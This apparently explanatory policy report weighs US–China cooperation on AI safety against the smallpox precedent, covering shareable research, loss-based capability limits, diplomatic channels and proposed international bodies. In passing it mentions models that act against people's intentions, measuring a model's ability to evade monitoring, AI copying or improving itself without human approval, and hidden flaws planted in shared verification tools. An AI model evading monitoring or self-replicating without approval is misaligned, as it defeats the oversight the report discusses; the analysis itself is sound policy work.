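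Neither the United States nor China wants a war that starts by accident. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not machines, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. This promise resembles the American offer of permissive action links because each country can keep it on its own without revealing much. It is also just as hard to check. A weaker nuclear power might have more reason to automate its launch decisions, and Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

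*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (Perry World House, University of Pennsylvania, 2026) suggests that agreements may be easier to reach on issues involving both AI and nuclear weapons than on other issues in either field. This is plausible for accidents, but 2026 was a bad year for nuclear agreements. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February without a successor, and a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement on a final document.

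### Which research could rivals share?

Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems behave as intended and on testing whether they do. Bucknall and colleagues assess which parts of it would be least risky for rivals to work on together. They distinguish coordination, in which countries pursue a common goal separately, from collaboration, in which they work on it jointly. Most smallpox aid was coordination, but the American and Soviet doctors who served in the WHO's campaigns were collaborating.

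They name four risks:

- Safety research may make AI in general more capable.
- It may help the rival more than it helps one's own country.
- It may expose secrets about other important technology.
- It may give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a way into a shared system.

They then apply these risks to four areas of work:

| Area | Example | Main concern | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
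| Verification | Proving how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's security | Less challenging |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments may bend standards to their own interests | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing centre for safety research | Partners may misuse it or tamper with it | More challenging |
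| Evaluations | Joint tests of what a model can do | Tests may reveal secrets or ways to make a model perform better | More challenging |

Verification is well suited to cooperation because checking a claim need not reveal much beyond the claim itself. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let others fly over their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. A partner could still build a flaw into the verification tools and use it later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and paying people who find flaws, which would make them harder to hide. Protocols are also well suited to cooperation because they consist mostly of what everyone already knows.

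Sharing evaluation techniques that bring out a model's best performance is a particular problem, because a rival could use them to improve its own models. For example, telling models to "think step by step" began as a simple way to get better answers, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products. Joint tests may also require giving the other side access to the models. Tests for false or biased answers would be safer to share than tests for hacking or weapons skills.

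Bucknall and colleagues do not rank verification against protocols, or infrastructure against evaluations, and they do not advise against the harder areas. Their ranking is based on expert judgement rather than experiments. It also covers only the risks of cooperating, not the benefits, and the safest areas may be the least useful. For example, a protocol based on existing knowledge cannot supply the missing remedy for loss of control. The ranking is more helpful for judging particular proposals. Of the three kinds of cooperation that ITIF recommends, incident reporting is among the easier, red-team testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) is among the harder, and joint research could be either.

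American and Chinese scientists already work together a lot. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, and it has stayed ahead since, although most American papers have no foreign co-author. The two governments have cooperated much less.

### Can anyone count progress?

Smallpox campaigns had a simple measure, the number of cases. A case in Delhi counted the same as a case in Lagos, and although governments missed most cases, everyone knew the target was zero. In late 2026, two American AI companies discussed whether AI could have a common measure too.

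In November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) that developers should compare their models on perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts the next piece of text, which is what developers first train it to do, in a stage called pretraining. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the piece that actually comes next, its average loss over N pieces is −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely pieces, so lower numbers mean better prediction.

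Under the proposal, companies would set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI also published its own figures, although this gave competitors a clearer picture of its position.

Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, gives them in detail:

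- Loss misses what models learn after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to reward them for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.
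- Companies could cheat cheaply, because changes in training can make the loss look worse without making the model weaker.
- A limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions.

OpenAI's figures support the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Progress in those years came almost entirely from training done after pretraining, so a limit on perplexity would have missed most of it. Mowshowitz still finds the measure useful because pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3.

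Comparing companies is also difficult. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of two companies' curves can be compared. Governments could easily misread such numbers, as the United States misread Soviet nuclear tests.

Other measures also have faults. Tests with a fixed set of questions stop being useful once models score near the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that scores on MMLU, a popular test, rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 90.2% in 2025, close to the highest score possible without cheating, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses a composite index instead and finds that progress became almost twice as fast in April 2024. Such an index can show that models are improving faster,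 but no particular score marks the point where they become dangerous. The amount of computing used in training is also a poor guide. 凤凰网 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train.

Kaplan would measure three things besides loss: a model's general ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are more directly related to the danger than loss is, but harder for an outsider to check.

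Perplexity is more like India's vaccination records, which looked good even where smallpox was still spreading, than like a count of smallpox cases. Health workers could discover that the records were misleading by looking for patients. Nobody has a comparable way to discover that a company's safety figures are wrong before a serious failure. The exchange was also between two companies in one country, and Chinese and American officials would have more reason to suspect each other's numbers.

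### How much of the precedent transfers?

The best argument for using the smallpox precedent is that the superpowers began cooperating before they trusted each other or had a complete solution. The Soviet plan of 1958 relied on mass vaccination, and health workers found a better method only later. Dattani writes that most people did not believe in eradication until a few years before it happened. By the same reasoning, China and the United States could begin with incident reports and research on verification, and improve their methods as they learn. Singer, also a co-author of Bucknall's, argues that the two countries can cooperate without trust or consensus. If one country found a reliable way to control advanced AI, it would have good reason to share it, since an accident in the other country could harm both.

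The best argument against the comparison with smallpox is that cooperation on AI safety could change who wins the AI race or speed it up. A limit on AI would preserve the leader's advantage, so the country behind would have reason to refuse it. One study that Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for this reason. Another study in the same review models technology races and finds that spending on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages competitors to release immature systems sooner. The smallpox vaccine had no such effect, because nobody took more risks with smallpox after being vaccinated.

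Smallpox cooperation is a convincing precedent for sharing warnings about terrorists, accident reports, and safety methods that a country can give away without losing much. These are also the contributions most like donated vaccine. For limits on the most advanced AI, arms control is a closer precedent than smallpox, because each country would have to give up something it wants and be able to check that the other had done the same.

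## Could an international body broker AI safety work between the United States and China?

In late 2026 no organisation does for AI what the WHO did for smallpox. The American and Chinese governments talk to each other directly, mainly about how to warn each other of accidents. The bodies that might mediate between them either do not include both countries or have no access to the most advanced models.

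### What the governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but no second round followed. The two governments returned to the subject under President Trump, who met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, written by specialists after the May meeting, called the promise of the new channels for consultation uncertain.

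On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York and discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). China's commerce ministry said that month's trade consultations included a first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Because the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva, this was the first dialogue only under the trade mechanism. The arrangement leaves AI safety to officials who negotiate tariffs, so a trade dispute could interrupt the dialogue.

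Xi's state visit followed on 23–25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh of the eight. The two sides agreed to set up an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and open a channel for AI incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts in the article thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

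The incident channel is still mostly a promise. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that nobody had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A person involved in the negotiations told 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, that there had been too little time in September to settle details. The account's commentary, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, says it was still undecided what counts as a major risk, which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what follows if it doesn't. Without those definitions, either government could keep quiet about an accident without breaking any promise.

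In a speech on the 10th, Bessent said that the November talks would also cover methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on the 19th. According to a Chinese state news report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control, while Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI.

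The next day Bessent was more specific. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes. In the same interview, he limited the agreement to "major" military operations, a much smaller commitment. The Chinese report on the meeting doesn't mention military decisions. Trump and Xi probably discussed the subject, since Biden and Xi had already agreed to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but the scope of any new agreement is unclear.

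It is also unclear whether the promised November dialogue took place. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's column in 财新网, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as due that month, and no public account seems to have appeared by early December. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Meanwhile, each government has been working against the other's AI industry. In the spring, a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" theft of frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The same day, China's foreign ministry criticised closed and exclusive groups when asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, as 曾 (2026) reported in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*. The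 United States and the Soviet Union were at least as hostile to each other in the 1960s, but neither tried to stop the other from making vaccine.

### Scientists, safety institutes and the United Nations

Unofficial contact began before most of this and has led to more substantive agreement. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. They met in Britain in October 2023, and then in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai by July 2025. In Beijing they proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, among other limits. In Venice they called for an international body to link national safety authorities and get governments to adopt minimum precautions. These scientists cannot commit their governments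 or AI companies, but they have shown that experts from both countries can agree on a fairly detailed text.

In November 2024, the United States convened an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI, in San Francisco. Its members were nine countries and the European Union, but not China. China presented its own counterpart, a group of existing universities and research institutes, in Paris the following February.

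Both countries belong to the United Nations, but the United States has given little support to its work in this area. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research on non-military AI and has no power to inspect or test anything. Even so, the United States voted against the list of panel members in February 2026. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that November, Trump again opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

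### Setting a common standard for tests

The WHO persuaded vaccine producers in both blocs to meet one standard and to check their results against a reference vaccine. The network of AI safety institutes has started similar work, but no Chinese laboratory took part in its first joint exercise. Members tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, and found that small differences in how they ran a test could change the result, which is the problem the reference vaccine was meant to solve.

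A simple way for a broker to extend this work to China would be to have laboratories in both countries test the same open-weight model, which anybody can download, and compare their scores. Neither side would have to reveal a secret model, and persistent differences in the scores would show that their methods differed. This approach would suit tests of reliability or resistance to misuse better than tests of weapons skills.

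A shared test is also less useful if nobody has to pass it. Abiri argues that the United States and China should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The WHO's vaccine standard was voluntary too, but producers had a reason to meet it because health ministries did not want vaccine that failed. Customers have less reason to refuse a powerful AI model that did badly on a safety test.

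### Dealing with faults in private

When Soviet vaccine failed its tests, the WHO's staff quietly told Moscow and helped fix it. Nobody does this for American and Chinese AI. In September 2025, the US government's testing centre did nearly the opposite. It published a report on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the Commerce Secretary used the report to warn against relying on foreign AI. The warning may have helped American buyers, but it gave Chinese companies little reason to report problems to the centre.

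Several of the largest American AI developers agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum has no Chinese members. Chinese law may be another obstacle. Rules from 2021 require companies to report software flaws to the government within two days and restrict what anyone may tell foreign organisations before a flaw is public. If officials applied those rules to AI models, a Chinese company could not privately report a flaw to an international body without permission.

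The planned incident channel could take on part of this work if the governments know what to report, but the companies would usually know first. Soviet officials could speak for Soviet vaccine laboratories because the state owned them, whereas the American government learns much of what it knows about the newest models from the companies that make them. OpenAI has asked governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing threats, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face also briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. Companies are clearly willing to talk to international bodies in general terms, but it is unclear whether they would report an embarrassing failure to a body that includes China.

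### Sharing laboratories and credit

Laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta took turns analysing smallpox specimens for the WHO. The AI equivalent would be a centre where American and Chinese researchers study the same advanced models, but export controls are now an obstacle. The November chip restrictions cover data centres abroad where Chinese organisations rent computing power, so a shared centre in a third country would presumably need an American exemption before Chinese researchers could log in.

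Americans can download and examine many of the best Chinese models without permission. But American companies mostly keep their best models on their own computers, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer theirs in China. American companies would therefore give up more secrecy than Chinese ones by joining an international body, and would gain little access that they don't already have.

A third country could still host work that needs no secret models. Singapore belongs to the network of safety institutes and is on good terms with both governments. In April 2025 it brought together researchers from American, Chinese and other institutions, who agreed on a list of priorities for AI safety research. A small research centre there that works on open models and verification tools looks like the most realistic form of shared laboratory.

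AI cooperation seems to have less need of a neutral body to take the credit, as the WHO did for smallpox. Both leaders evidently find it useful to be seen dealing with each other. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that his efforts would "go down in history" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They do compete over who sets the terms, including what to call the technology. The White House said in September that China had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese list of results calls it AI.

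### Proposals for a new body

Most proposals for an international AI organisation copy an existing one. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect and audit the most advanced projects. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) compared several designs, including a scientific panel and a joint safety laboratory. The same year, Trager and other colleagues proposed that an international organisation should certify governments rather than companies, as in civil aviation. Countries would then refuse to trade in AI products with jurisdictions that failed certification.

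| Model | What the body would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change panel | Assess the evidence on AI risks | Companies keep much of the evidence to themselves |
| Atomic energy agency | Inspect the most advanced projects | Inspectors could learn valuable secrets |
| Civil aviation organisation | Certify each government's regulation | The two governments would have to accept similar rules |
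| CERN, the European physics laboratory | Pool researchers and computers for safety work | Export controls, and limited access to advanced models |

China has also proposed an international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang called for in July 2025 and which China wanted to base in Shanghai. It could help countries that have little say over AI, much as the WHO gave newly independent countries a way to press for smallpox eradication. But it would be at a disadvantage as a broker between China and the United States, because China would be its founder and host. The WHO had its headquarters in neutral Switzerland, although an American ran its smallpox unit.

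The most common objection to all these bodies is that they would leak capabilities to a rival. American officials have particular reason to believe this because they already accuse China of stealing from American companies. Bessent has also said that keeping a technological lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On that view, the United States should withhold even a safety method if it would help China catch up.

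The objection is much stronger against a joint laboratory or inspectors with access to the newest American models than against a body that collects accident reports or compares tests of public models. Ho and colleagues also warn that a joint laboratory might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most needed. The WHO had less of this problem, because a country could lend it an epidemiologist without much weakening its own defences.

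Another objection is that two governments do not need a broker. The United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's nuclear tests without one, and Washington and Beijing have set up their dialogue without one. For an emergency warning, a third party might only cause delay. But direct talks depend on the leaders' interest, a weakness that a standing organisation can partly correct. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's competitive value makes joint action very difficult. A technical staff that kept comparing tests between summits would not remove that conflict, but officials would not have to start again each time relations improved.

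### The United States leaves the WHO

The WHO, which brokered smallpox eradication, has lost American support. President Trump gave notice of withdrawal in January 2025, and the United States considers that it left on 22 January 2026, using a right to withdraw that it had reserved when it joined. It had not paid its dues for 2024 and 2025, roughly $260 million. The WHO had already cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, partly because it expected to lose its largest contributor. In 2026 Health Policy Watch reported that the World Health Assembly was to suspend American voting rights. Since only members have voting rights, the Assembly evidently still treats the United States as a member in arrears.

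The WHO treated the Soviet Union much the same way after the walkout of 1949, and the Soviets proposed smallpox eradication within about a year of returning. A great power that leaves an organisation may therefore cooperate with it again, and returning is much easier if the organisation has kept the country's membership open.

An AI safety body would find it much harder to manage without the United States than the young WHO did without the Soviet Union. An American withdrawal could take away money, staff and access to several of the leading AI companies at once. Such withdrawals are not limited to the WHO. In January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international organisations, including the climate panel that many people want to use as a model for an AI body.

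The founders of such a body could prepare for this by spreading its funding and testing laboratories across several other countries, so that it could keep working if either great power left. But they could do little about the time lost while a member was away. When the Soviet Union returned after eight years, smallpox was still the same disease, with the same vaccine. A government that left an AI body in 2026 and returned in 2034 would find very different systems, and might have missed the years in which its help mattered most.
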